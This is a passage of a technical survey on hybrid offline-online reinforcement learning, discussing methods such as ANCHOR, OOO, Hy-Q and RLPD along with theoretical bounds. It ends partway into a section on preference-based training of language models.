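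Cho and colleagues compared the methods without the log on six maze, kitchen and robotic-hand tasks, with five seeds each. The table shows average success rates in per cent. The early drop is the difference between the initial rate and the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps.

| Method | Before interaction | Early drop | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7 | 11.7 | 95.7 |
| WSRL | 45.0 | 36.7 | 84.2 |
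| Cal-QL | 44.3 | 34.5 | 69.2 |
| CQL | 41.3 | 38.5 | 61.7 |

All four used a 5,000-step warm-up, so the anchor adds a benefit that a warm-up can't. The largest difference was on a kitchen task, where WSRL's success rate fell by 68 points and ANCHOR's by six. Part of ANCHOR's lead may come from tuning, since Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 setting combinations for it on each task but mostly used published settings for the other methods. The small CQL penalty they allow on fresh data is probably seldom needed, since the best value was zero on four tasks and a fifth of the offline strength on the two kitchen tasks.

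Without an anchor, the policy changed quickly and collapsed early. When β stayed at its initial value, the early drop was small but the final success rate was often lower, so the anchor has to be temporary.

Many offline methods, such as TD3+BC, keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Once the log is gone, the only recorded actions left are the agent's own recent ones. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, show that continued imitation then erases what the policy learned from the log. In one of their algorithms, a policy trained by imitation proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. Performance collapsed when this policy kept imitating fresh data, whether the imitation term had a tenth or ten times its usual weight. When they instead froze the policy and trained only the Q-function, the agent kept improving and often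 performed nearly as well as it did with the full log.

Freezing helped across 35 tasks, though with only three seeds per task. A warm-up of 25,000 transitions prevented the total collapse but wasn't a substitute for freezing. The earlier Islam and colleagues stopped the imitation, the better the agent usually did. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 0.85 when they stopped immediately, 0.71 when they stopped after 200,000 steps and 0.40 when they never stopped.

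Freezing worked only with policies that can represent several quite different actions in the same state. With Gaussian policies, which spread their actions around a single average, performance collapsed with or without imitation. ANCHOR's policies are also Gaussian, but they can move away from the pre-trained policy as β falls.

Protecting the pre-trained policy doesn't help if it has learned nothing useful. On the ball-moving task, where pre-trained policies rarely succeed, neither ANCHOR nor any of the methods compared with it improved without the log. When Nakamoto and colleagues kept the log while training Cal-QL on the same task, its score rose from 3 to 98.

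## Optimism for collecting data, pessimism for the final policy

Most methods for moving from offline to online training produce a single policy that both collects the fresh data and gets deployed. On the view that purpose should decide the update rule, an agent should be optimistic about all its data, logged or fresh, when it chooses what to try next, and pessimistic about the same data when it picks a policy for people to rely on. Interaction can correct an overestimate during exploration, but not after deployment if the policy no longer learns. Steier notes that optimism in that case produces policies that confidently choose poorly supported actions.

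Suppose the optimistic newcomer from the commute example has a colleague who is visiting for one day and asks for the best route. On the first morning, the newcomer takes the bike but should recommend the bus. The newcomer rides the tram from the second morning on, but the pessimistic recommendation remains the bus until after the sixth morning. By then, the six recorded tram trips average about 33 minutes with a width of about 8, and the tram's cautious estimate of 41.5 minutes is lower than the bus's 43. The two choices differ because the newcomer can use what they learn from each ride on later mornings, while the colleague will travel only once.

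### Retraining after exploration

*Offline Pretraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma et al., 2023) applies this idea to deep networks with a three-stage method, Offline-to-Online-to-Offline learning (OOO).

1. Pre-train an exploration policy on the log, using the task reward plus a novelty bonus.
2. Let this policy act for a fixed number of steps while it continues to learn from logged and fresh data with the same combined reward.
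3. Train a separate policy from scratch on every logged and fresh transition, using a pessimistic offline algorithm and the task reward alone.

In the main version, IQL trains both policies, and the bonus comes from random network distillation. The exploration policy is less optimistic than UCBVI's because it combines raised rewards with IQL's restrained Bellman targets.

A small example shows why the second policy can be better than the one that collected its data. A point must get around a wall to reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1. The log contains 100 noisy runs that all pass above the wall, although the route below is much shorter. When IQL continues training without a bonus, it explores only near the recorded route and never finds the shorter one. Since the log already shows a way to the goal, only a large bonus draws the agent elsewhere. Mark and colleagues used a bonus of about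 5/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to a place, so after 25 visits the bonus is still about 1, the same as the reward at the goal.

With this bonus, the agent explores much more widely, and some of its runs reach the goal from below. However, its policy is worse at reaching the goal than that of the agent without the bonus, because the combined reward favours visiting new places over getting there. None of its runs follows the shortest path. A new IQL policy, trained on the same data without the bonus, joins pieces of those runs into the best route.

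Separate training also lets the second policy learn from a different mix of data. If only 100 transitions in a million earned a reward, about one in 40 uniformly drawn batches of 256 would contain a rewarded transition. On the hardest tasks, Mark and colleagues therefore drew a fixed share of the samples from rewarded transitions. With a share of 10%, each batch would contain about 26. The exploration policy continues to learn from the original mix.

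This reweighting suits simulators in which an action always has the same result. If results were partly random, the reweighting would replay lucky outcomes more often than unlucky ones, and the pessimistic stage would overestimate the actions that led to them.

### Where the gains come from

The table shows average scores. The standard tasks are three robotic-hand tasks and three simulated-kitchen tasks. To create the tasks with incomplete logs, Mark and colleagues removed all data near the goal in two mazes and cut demonstrations of hammering a nail to their first 20 steps, so most end before the hand lifts the hammer.

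| Base algorithm | Tasks | Base algorithm | With OOO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Six standard tasks | 66.7 | 84.3 | 26% |
| Cal-QL, 250,000 steps | Six standard tasks | 65.6 | 75.0 | 14% |
| IQL | Three tasks with incomplete logs | 44.3 | 114 | 157% |
| RLPD with a novelty bonus | Two robots with sparse rewards, no log | 27.5 | 73 | 165% |

The gains with IQL are the most convincing. With OOO, IQL improved on five of the six standard tasks and tied on the sixth, and its score for moving a ball with the robotic hand rose from 23 to 61. With Cal-QL, more than half of the gain came from one kitchen task, and the scores on the other two kitchen tasks fell. Without OOO, Cal-QL came close to the maximum score when it had the usual one to four million steps.

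On the incomplete logs, OOO's lead over other methods depends on the hammer task, where it scored 104 and no method without retraining scored more than 17. In one maze, TD3 with a novelty bonus did slightly better than OOO. In the other, PEX, which combines a pre-trained policy with one that continues to learn online, reached the goal in 29% of attempts, compared with 21% for OOO. The 165% gain for RLPD is measured against a version of RLPD that already had a bonus, because RLPD alone never reached the goal on either robot.

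Removing the bonus explains more of the improvement than starting with new networks does. When Mark and colleagues retrained a policy from scratch but kept the bonus, it did much worse than OOO. The bonus also didn't fade during exploration. It stayed well above zero on the ball-moving task and rose in the maze where OOO reached the goal in 21% of attempts. This may be because the software rescales the bonus by a running estimate of its spread.

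That comparison doesn't test pessimism, since IQL trained both policies. A better test replaced IQL with TD3 in the last stage. With the same data, TD3 failed to learn a useful policy in the maze or on the ball-moving task, and its Q-values exploded. This agrees with the paired-agent experiments, in which ordinary Q-learning failed on data that another agent had chosen. Yarats and colleagues had suggested that pessimism is unnecessary if exploration is thorough enough, but the novelty bonus evidently didn't explore thoroughly enough here. The test covers only two tasks and one greedy algorithm, so other greedy methods might still succeed.

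The Cal-QL version also suggests that collecting data and training the final policy need different rules. For its last stage, plain CQL worked better than Cal-QL. Cal-QL's floor under the value estimates protects a policy during later online training, but the final policy isn't trained online afterward.

OOO needs no extra interaction, but it needs more computation. Each final policy takes two million updates with IQL, and measuring how good the final policy would be at several points in training requires retraining it each time. In the maze, continuing from the previous final policy to save time gave much worse results than starting from scratch. The last stage also has the usual tuning problems of offline learning. With CQL, Mark and colleagues had to use a smaller network on one task and scale down the rewards on another.

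The method as described also doesn't account for how badly the exploration policy performs while it collects data. In one environment, Mark and colleagues repeatedly replaced the exploration policy with the latest retrained one. Returns during exploration rose sharply, and the final policy performed about as well as before.

### Upper bounds during learning, lower bounds at the end

Huang and colleagues prove guarantees for this combination of optimistic data collection and pessimistic choice of the final policy. Their algorithm requires an estimated value V̂(π) for every policy π and a width U(π) that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimate's error.

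1. Before each episode, compute V̂ and U from all logged and fresh data.
2. Run the policy with the highest V̂ + U and add the episode to the data.
3. After the last episode, return the policy with the highest V̂ − U.

With N₀ logged and N₁ online episodes, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that

- suboptimality gap ≤ c / √(N₀/C* + N₁)
- regret ≤ c · N₁ / √(N₀/C⁻ + N₁)

The constant c is of order H²√(SA) for a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. C* measures how well the log covers the best policy. C⁻ is the same measure for the worst-covered policy among those that fall short of the best by at least about 1/√(N₀ + N₁). Each coefficient is the squared ratio of the error in estimating a policy's value from the log to the error in estimating the behaviour policy's value. The log is worth N₀/C* online episodes for the final policy and N₀/C⁻ for regret.

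Suppose the agent chooses among four complete policies, has a log of 10,000 episodes and runs 2,500 more. For simplicity, the table replaces Huang and colleagues' coefficient with the earlier one, which here is one divided by a policy's share of the log. The bounds are in units of c.

| Log | C* | C⁻ | Bound on the gap | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.020 | 50 |
| Best policy only | 1 | infinite | 0.009 | 50 |
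| 1% best policy, 33% each of the others | 100 | 3 | 0.020 | 33 |
| 25% of each policy | 4 | 4 | 0.014 | 35 |

The gap depends on C* because the guarantee for a pessimistic choice involves only the width of the best policy's confidence interval, and data from bad policies does little to narrow it. Regret depends on C⁻ because the agent runs an inferior policy only while it has the highest upper bound, and logged data from that policy lowers the bound.

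A log of optimal behaviour doesn't reduce regret, because the agent has no way to identify the behaviour as optimal and must still rule out the alternatives. Imitating the log would work perfectly here, but Huang and colleagues want an algorithm that works for any log. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on how either bound depends on the number of episodes and the coverage coefficient.

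Their simulations agree with the theory. In one, episodes had three steps, with five states and ten actions, and the behaviour policies ranged from optimal to clearly inferior. The closer the behaviour policy was to optimal, the smaller the final gap and the higher the regret. Regret was even slightly higher with the log from the optimal policy than with no log, because that log reduced the widths of the best actions and so made the other actions look relatively more attractive to an optimistic agent.

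The two kinds of log differ less in problems with states than in the table. C⁻ accounts for every clearly inferior policy, including one that copies the best policy until the last step and then makes a mistake. A log that covers such a policy well must also cover most of the states the best policy visits. In practice, a log that reduces regret has to be broad, and a collection of bad runs may not be enough.

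The bounds also suggest that choosing the final policy pessimistically helps most when the log already contains good behaviour. An optimistic learner could instead return the policy from a randomly chosen past episode, whose expected gap is the regret divided by N₁. With a log of the best policy, this random choice has a bound of 0.020, compared with 0.009 for the pessimistic choice. With a log of mostly inferior policies, the random choice has the better bound, 0.013 compared with 0.020.

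### Two algorithms for two goals

Huang and colleagues use the same exploration for both goals, then choose a final policy pessimistically if one is needed. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2024) instead proposes a separate algorithm for each goal. Both algorithms apply to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features.

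RAPPEL aims for a final policy close to optimal. It first explores without using rewards, until the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is small for every feature vector φ. The matrix Λ summarises both logged and fresh data, so the agent concentrates on what the log lacks. RAPPEL then runs a pessimistic offline algorithm, a refinement of PEVI, on all the data. It extends an approach that Li, Zhan and colleagues showed to save samples in problems with few states.

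HYRULE is designed for low regret. It takes an optimistic online algorithm and computes its initial estimates from the log, as if the agent had experienced the logged episodes itself.

Their guarantees, ignoring logarithmic factors, are

- gap of RAPPEL ≤ √(c_off · d · H⁴ / N₀) + √(d_on · d · H⁴ / N₁)
- regret of HYRULE ≤ N₁ · √(c_off² · d · H³ / N₀) + √(d_on · d · H³ · N₁)

Both bounds divide the states and actions into a part that the log covers and a part that the agent must explore. c_off is larger when the log covers the first part less evenly, and d_on is the number of feature dimensions in the second. If a very large log covers all but five of 20 dimensions, HYRULE's regret bound is half the bound for online learning alone. HYRULE achieves the bound for the best division without needing that division as input, whereas RAPPEL's user must decide how thoroughly to explore.

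The theory still requires impractically large samples. The proof for HYRULE requires at least on the order of d¹³H¹⁴ logged episodes and as many online ones. With 20 features (d) and ten steps per episode (H), that is about 8 × 10³⁰ of each.

RAPPEL returns one fixed policy, which people can examine before they use it. It doesn't use rewards during exploration, so the same data can be used to learn policies for several tasks. But the agent may perform very badly while it explores. HYRULE is designed to perform well in every episode, but its guarantee for a final policy holds only if the user picks one of its past policies at random. Tan and colleagues use medicine as an example for both algorithms. A hospital may need a fixed policy at the end, but doctors also have to consider how patients do in the meantime.

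The experiments used a small version of Tetris and a log from a policy designed to play badly. RAPPEL produced a better final policy from 200 logged games and 100 exploratory ones than from 300 games of either kind. Starting HYRULE from logged data also reduced its regret. These results support combining the two kinds of data, but the experiments didn't include a greedy learner, so they can't show whether optimism or pessimism was necessary.

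Tan and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They conjecture that optimism helps with exploration and pessimism helps with learning from the combined data, which is the argument from purpose. But they note that other hybrid methods use only one bias or neither, and that when either is beneficial "remains an open question".

### Logs from a different environment

All these guarantees assume that the log comes from the environment in which the agent now acts. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses optimism for collecting data and pessimism for the final policy, but allows the log's transition probabilities to differ from the environment's, for example because the log came from an imperfect simulator. The user has to supply a limit ν on how much they can differ for each state and action.

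Their algorithms compute every confidence bound twice. One version uses only fresh data. The other uses all data and adds an extra width of

H · ν · (logged records) / (logged + fresh records)

for the possible error from the log. To collect data, MIN-UCB-VI uses the smaller of the two upper bounds. To choose a final policy, MAX-LCB-VI uses the larger of the two lower bounds. Each therefore relies on whichever valid bound is tighter.

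Suppose an option has 10,000 logged rewards that average 0.5, and its true mean may have changed by up to 0.1 since they were logged. Fresh rewards average 0.6. The bounds below use a basic width of 1/√n.

| Fresh records | Range from fresh data | Range from all data | Upper bound used | Lower bound used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

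The logged data rule out very high values from the start, which can reduce the exploration needed, while the fresh data soon provide the better lower bound. As in Adaptive Policy Learning, the origin of a record matters, but here it affects only the width. The choice to add or subtract that width depends on whether the policy is for collecting data or for final use.

Small changes in the environment can make the log useless in this analysis, because their effects add up over an episode. If an action is worse than the best one by Δ, its logged records lower the regret bound only when ν is below about Δ/H³, ignoring constants. With ten steps per episode and a Δ of 0.5, the limit is 0.0005. If the environment has changed too much, the bound is the same as for online learning alone.

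The user also has to know ν in advance. In bandits, no method can guarantee an improvement over purely online learning without some knowledge of the difference. Wu and colleagues point out that the same holds for problems with states, since bandits are a special case. They propose a way to learn ν during interaction, but this can raise the regret bound by a factor of about H√(SA) when the log is misleading.

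Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, also assume a known limit on how much the offline and online environments differ. Their algorithm keeps two sets of plausible environments, one based on online data and one on all data, and plans optimistically over the environments in both sets. Its regret is never of a higher order than that of online learning alone. The tolerable difference between the environments grows in proportion to the coverage of the offline data. In simulations, a method that merged the data without adjustment did much worse when the environments differed a lot.

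Zhang and Sinclair also tested whether it helps to be pessimistic about the logged data before exploring optimistically. Their algorithm learns how the environment works by assigning values to possible next states and predicting the value of the state that follows each recorded action. If all states had the same value, every prediction would be trivially correct and the algorithm would learn nothing. They compared values from a pessimistic offline algorithm with values chosen to test the next states that earlier samples had tested least. Over 50 runs on a problem with five states and ten actions, both versions beat purely online learning, but the pessimistic version consistently had higher regret than the other.

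Zhang and Sinclair contrast this result with the work of Zheng and colleagues, who use pessimism for logged data and drop it for fresh data. The result supports the argument from purpose, since the goal was low regret and the log helped most as a source of information about the environment. But the experiment only concerns how to estimate transitions in a small problem. It doesn't show that the penalty on logged samples is unnecessary in deep networks, where it also keeps Q-values from growing out of control.

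### When one policy has both jobs

The rule is harder to apply when the policy that collects data is also the one people depend on. Every advertisement a website shows both earns money and produces data, so the site can't wait until the end to be cautious. In bandits, OTO's exploration budget is one way to handle this.

*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) considers a policy that learns entirely offline and stays fixed while deployed. It has to do its main task and also collect useful data for a later round of offline training. A policy that stays in familiar states collects little new information, but one that strays too far may reach states from which it can't recover. The proposed training reward therefore directs the policy towards the edge of the region that the existing data covers well.

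Safety can also require pessimism during exploration. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), relies on a cautious prior policy and uses pessimism to stay safe while it learns, but also adds a reward for exploring. In a test on a real race car, the prior policy came from pessimistic offline training on about ten minutes of driving data. SOOPER then learned a nearly optimal policy and satisfied the safety constraint throughout. Experiments that varied the amount of pessimism during learning showed a trade-off between pessimism and exploration.

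## Learning from both sources with neither penalty nor bonus

A penalty protects an agent from overestimates it can't test, and a bonus leads it to good actions it hasn't tried. An agent with both offline and online data may need neither. It can test its overestimates by acting on them, and if the offline data already contains good behaviour, the agent doesn't have to discover that behaviour itself.

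### Greedy Q-learning on pooled data

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid RL*, built an algorithm on this idea and called it Hy-Q (hybrid Q-learning). It repeats three steps.

1. Act greedily on the current Q-values, which start at zero, and record the results.
2. Pool the new records with the log and all earlier online records.
3. Start at the last step of an episode and work backwards, fitting the Q-values to the Bellman targets of the pooled data by least squares.

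The proof for Hy-Q splits the regret against a comparison policy into two sums, as the proof for Cal-QL does. The first sum is large only if the agent underestimates the comparison policy's value. UCBVI prevents this with bonuses, while Hy-Q relies on the log. An underestimate comes from Bellman errors along the policy's path, which are differences between Q-values and their expected targets. If the log covers that path, the regression keeps those errors small.

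The second sum is large only if the agent overestimates the value of its own policy. PEVI rules this out with penalties, while Hy-Q relies on fresh data. If the Q-values are wrong along the agent's own path, the agent must be visiting states and actions unlike those in its data, so the new records give it new information. Song and colleagues call this "explore-or-terminate". Either the Q-values are accurate where the current policy goes, and the policy is about as good as any that the log covers, or the agent is exploring without a bonus.

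Their smallest example has a start state A, from which the agent goes left to B or right to C. Both actions in B give a reward of 1. In C, one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, but the logged data covers only A and B, so the learner can't tell which is which. Going left and going right therefore look equally good. A greedy offline learner may go right and then choose the wrong action in C every time. Hy-Q can make the same mistake, but it learns which action is right from its first failure in C.

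A penalty on C would also solve this small problem by sending the agent to B. Song and colleagues object mainly to the computation that penalties and bonuses require in large problems. Even with linear features, finding the action with the highest bonus can be NP-hard when there are very many actions. Hy-Q needs only least squares and a way to find the action with the highest Q-value. When Song and colleagues published it, nobody knew of an efficient algorithm for purely offline or purely online learning under the same assumptions.

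### What the guarantee requires

The theorem rests on three assumptions about the problem. The first is Bellman completeness, which means that computing the expected targets from any candidate Q-function gives another candidate. The second is a low bilinear rank d, which limits how many essentially different ways the Q-values can be wrong along the agent's path. The third is that the log covers a good policy, with coverage measured by a transfer coefficient:

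C = largest possible value of (average Bellman error along the policy's path) / (root-mean-square Bellman error on the log)

This requirement is weaker than a finite concentrability coefficient. The log can lack some of the states and actions that the policy reaches, as long as small errors on the log imply small errors there too, for example because the features are similar. As with pessimistic offline methods, the log has to cover only the policy that the agent is meant to match, so interaction relaxes the coverage requirement much as a penalty does.

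Over T rounds, the regret against any covered policy is at most of the order of

max(C, 1) · V_max · √(dH²T · log|F|)

where V_max is the highest possible total reward, H is the number of steps and F is the set of candidate Q-functions. The theorem assumes that the log has as many samples per step as the agent will collect online. If the log's share of the training data shrank towards zero, the agent could forget what the log shows about the good policy, and the first sum would grow again. Song and colleagues therefore keep a fixed share of logged samples in every update.

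### A lock with a hundred steps

The first test was a combination lock with 100 steps and ten actions at each step. One action keeps the agent on the good path, and any other moves it permanently to a worse one, so random choices would open the lock about once in 10¹⁰⁰ episodes. One log came from a nearly optimal policy, and the other paired states from the best policy's path with random actions.

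Hy-Q solved the task with each log, using 500,000 logged samples and at most 25 million online ones. BRIEE, an online algorithm with a guarantee for this kind of problem, needed five to ten times as many samples in total. Behaviour cloning failed with both logs, and CQL failed with the second. CQL's penalty depends on which actions are common in the log, and all ten were equally common in the second log.

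The second test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. Given a log of 100,000 samples, half from a random policy, Hy-Q learned with less than a tenth of the online experience that random network distillation needed. CQL and behaviour cloning failed on that mixture even with a million samples, and so did an earlier hybrid method designed for expert demonstrations.

The comparison with random network distillation doesn't count the exploration needed to produce the other half of the log, which came from an expert policy that Song and colleagues had trained with the same novelty bonus. Hy-Q shows that an agent doesn't have to repeat such exploration once the results are in the log.

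### Half of each batch from the log

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked whether an ordinary online deep learning algorithm could use a log in the same way. Simply adding the log to SAC's buffer worked badly. Their algorithm, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), starts from untrained networks and changes SAC in three ways.

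1. Half of each batch comes from the log and half from the agent's own replay buffer.
2. Layer normalisation in the Q-networks rescales their internal features to a fixed size.
3. An ensemble, usually of ten Q-networks as in REDQ, makes many updates for every step in the environment.

Layer normalisation limits the Q-values a network can assign to unusual actions. The Q-value is a weighted sum of the network's last features, which in an ordinary network can grow without limit as an action moves away from the data. If normalisation keeps the length of those features to at most 1, the Q-value can't exceed the length of the weight vector, however unusual the action. Training can still raise this bound by increasing the weights.

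On 21 simulated tasks with ten seeds each, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method for each group of tasks. It reached a high success rate in all six AntMaze tasks with less than a third of the usual amount of interaction. On a door-opening task with a robotic hand, it scored 2.5 times as high as the best earlier method. Pre-trained methods often performed better at the start, but RLPD typically caught up within about 10,000 steps.

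The ablations suggest which parts matter and where.

- **Normalisation** mattered most with narrow data. When Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human demonstrations from a log of 500 hand-control episodes, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks.
- **Equal sampling** beat putting the log into the replay buffer at the start. With a large log of medium quality, the latter helped early but limited later improvement, probably because too few samples were fresh.
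- **The exact share** mattered less. Drawing 25% of samples from the log slightly improved the final result on one Walker2d dataset but slowed learning on tasks with sparse rewards. Training on the log alone didn't work.
- **The ensemble** was the best of three ways to keep frequent updates from overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did well on Walker2d but poorly with sparse rewards.

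Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agent also caught up with its active counterpart at an equal split, although the passive agent had neither normalisation nor an ensemble.

### Whether RLPD is secretly pessimistic

RLPD's Bellman target uses the smallest estimate among one or two randomly chosen networks. With two networks, the minimum is the same lower confidence bound that TD3 and REDQ use, and *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) describes the critic as having a "pessimistic target". With one, the target has no penalty. In both cases, the policy maximises the average of the whole ensemble.

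Comparing one network with two therefore directly tests whether RLPD needs the pessimism. On the largest AntMaze task with varied data, taking the minimum of two networks reduced performance, and switching to one was crucial for good results. The same happened when a simulated humanoid had to learn to walk from camera images. Ball and colleagues recommend starting with two networks and then trying one, so RLPD is mildly pessimistic on some tasks and greedy on others.

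Normalisation is not a pessimistic update by the definitions used here. It limits overestimates, which is one purpose of a penalty, but it doesn't lower an unfamiliar action's value relative to a familiar one. If the network predicts 12 for an untried action and 10 for a common one, and both values are within the bound, the agent takes the untried action. CQL or PEVI might reverse that order. The use of normalisation does show that deep networks trained without a penalty need some other protection against runaway values.

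### RLPD in later comparisons

RLPD soon became a standard tool. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, uses it as its core algorithm. Li, Zhou and Levine observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) that methods that adjust their pessimism during interaction can be hard to tune and sometimes learn more slowly than this simpler approach.

Pre-training can still improve results. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports average scores across eight D4RL datasets for the running robots of 93 for plain RLPD, 96 with offline pre-training and 100 with an additional pre-training phase that uses online data. Most of the gain from 96 to 100 comes from Hopper, where plain RLPD varied a lot between runs. Plain RLPD did best on Walker2d's random data. In WSRL's comparisons with RLPD, each method was ahead on some tasks.

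These scores are weak evidence of performance on harder problems. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated and uses OGBench, a newer and generally harder set of tasks. On long robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards, Li, Zhou and Levine's Q-chunking outperformed the best earlier offline-to-online methods. It plans several actions at a time and keeps these sequences close to recorded ones. This constraint is a pessimistic update by the definitions used here, but its purpose is exploration. Recorded sequences move the robot somewhere useful, whereas random single actions tend to leave it near its starting position.

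RLPD is still used as a baseline, for example in *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and as a component of other methods. *Simple Flow Gradient* keeps RLPD's sampling and critic and replaces only the policy, using a pre-trained one that can represent several different actions in the same state. Training includes nothing to keep this policy close to the recorded actions or to its pre-trained version.

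### When mixing saves samples

Hy-Q's guarantee makes learning computationally easier but doesn't show that an agent with both kinds of data needs fewer samples. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, found that it sometimes can't do with fewer. Their learner has a reference policy and decides before each episode whether to run that policy or another. To come within ε of the best policy, it has two obvious options:

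- run only the reference policy and learn pessimistically from the data, which takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes
- ignore the reference policy and explore optimistically, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes

They proved that every mixture needs at least about H³S · min(C*, A)/ε² episodes in the worst case, so the better of the two options is already optimal. In the hard problems behind the proof, the reference policy chooses at random among C* of the A actions, including the best one. Knowing this rules out the other actions, but the learner still has to compare the remaining C*, whether by exploring or by following the reference policy.

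This result assumes that the reference policy covers the best policy at every step. Xie and colleagues also studied the case where it does so only up to a certain step. Their algorithm HOOVI follows the reference policy up to that step, explores the remaining steps optimistically, and then learns the early steps pessimistically.

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) allows the gaps in the log to be anywhere. The log can miss a fraction σ of the best policy's visits, and C*(σ) is the concentrability coefficient of the rest. The algorithm needs about H³S · C*(σ)/ε² episodes in total, of which H³SA · min(Hσ, 1)/ε² must be online. It doesn't need σ as an input.

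The table applies these formulas to a problem with 20 steps and ten actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its entries are in units of H³S/ε² episodes, and the coefficient is 2 wherever coverage is good.

| Coverage of the best policy | Offline only | Online only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| First 18 of 20 steps | 100 or more, with random actions in the last two steps | 10 | 1.8 |
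| All but 0.5% of its visits | No guarantee | 10 | 2, at least half of them online |

Mixing therefore helps when the log covers most, but not all, of what the best policy does. However, Li and colleagues' guarantee applies only to very large samples. Even with five states, two actions and ten steps, their proof requires on the order of 10³² online episodes.

HOOVI uses optimism and pessimism in turn, and Li and colleagues' algorithm, which RAPPEL extends, explores deliberately and ends with pessimistic offline learning, so none of these savings comes from dropping both biases. The results support using both kinds of data, but they don't show that a greedy learner would save as much.

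Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, extended the theory to general sets of Q-functions. Their algorithm, DISC-GOLF, keeps every Q-function that fits the logged and fresh data reasonably well and acts on the one that promises the most reward. With N₀ logged and N₁ online episodes, its regret is at most of the order of

√(N₁² · C_off / N₀) + √(N₁ · C_on)

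times a factor that depends on the number of steps and the set of Q-functions. C_off measures how well the log covers one part of the problem, and C_on how hard the other part is to explore. The bound holds for the best way of dividing the problem, which the algorithm never has to find, as with HYRULE. In a problem with few states, if a very large log covers 90% of the states and actions well, the regret bound falls to about a third of the bound without a log.

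In Tan and Xu's small forest-management simulation, an optimistic agent spent more time on poorly covered states and actions when it started with a log from a poor or mediocre policy than when it had no log. They measured coverage rather than reward and didn't test a greedy agent.

### When the log misses the good region

Suppose a log for the earlier corridor contains the results of both actions in the first ten rooms only. The only reward is at the far end, so every reward in the log is 0. Q-values of zero fit the log perfectly, along with every new episode that fails to reach the end. By the explore-or-terminate argument, Hy-Q has finished. Its policy is as good as any that the log covers, since they all earn nothing. If Hy-Q breaks ties at random, it reaches the end about once in a million episodes, as it would without the log.

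An optimistic agent with the same log has only ten wrong actions left to rule out, and reaches the end by the 11th episode. An agent that repeats the longest recorded runs and then acts at random succeeds about once in a thousand episodes. A single successful run in the log would be enough for Hy-Q, because its Bellman targets would propagate the reward back to the first room.

Deep networks face the same difficulty. When Mark and colleagues ran RLPD without a log on two robots with sparse rewards, it never reached the goal. SAC's randomness and RLPD's many updates don't help until the agent finds its first reward. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) notes that sparse rewards and long tasks can make useful discoveries so rare that exploration becomes the main problem. A pre-trained policy may not solve this problem, because exploring from a narrow policy can be slow, as *From Static Policies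 to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Tan and Xu conjecture that optimism is unnecessary when the log covers a good policy and can help otherwise. In practice, the agent doesn't know the best policy, so it can't readily tell whether the log covers it. The problem is at least visible when the log contains no rewards. It is harder to notice with the travel diary, which contains a decent route, because the greedy newcomer keeps taking the bus and never learns that the tram is faster.

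## Different rules for old and new samples in language-model training

A language model is a policy for writing text. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning. The reward usually applies to the whole answer and comes from a model of people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result.

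In language-model training, offline data are solutions by another model, answers from older versions of the same model, or stored comparisons between answers. Online data are answers the current model has just written. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), offline data let a model learn from stronger models and reuse past experience. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) explains that data from an older or different model can also degrade learning, because a language model's output is very sensitive to its parameters.

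Several methods for training language models treat old and new samples differently, as Adaptive Policy Learning does for robots. Some of their rules are pessimistic or optimistic about uncertain values, while others only correct for the difference between the policy that generated the answers and the one being trained.

### One regulariser with two signs

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt. The usual assumption is that answer y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function. The standard method finds the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most likely, then trains the policy π to maximise

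J(r, π) = average reward − β · KL(π, reference model)

The reference model is the language model before preference training. This method is greedy with respect to the estimated rewards, because it treats an estimate based on four comparisons the same as one based on 400.

Confidence widths are very hard to compute for a large language model. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid them by biasing the reward estimate itself. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function that minimises

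ℓ(r) − s · α · J*(r)

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and J*(r) is the highest J that any policy could reach if r were correct. The sign s is +1 for online learning and −1 for offline learning. When several reward functions fit the data about equally well, VPO favours one with a high J*(r) online and one with a low J*(r) offline.

Comparisons only reveal differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave ℓ unchanged but raise J* by 10. VPO therefore requires the average reward of answers from a fixed "calibration policy" to be zero. The objective then reduces to a loss for the policy alone:

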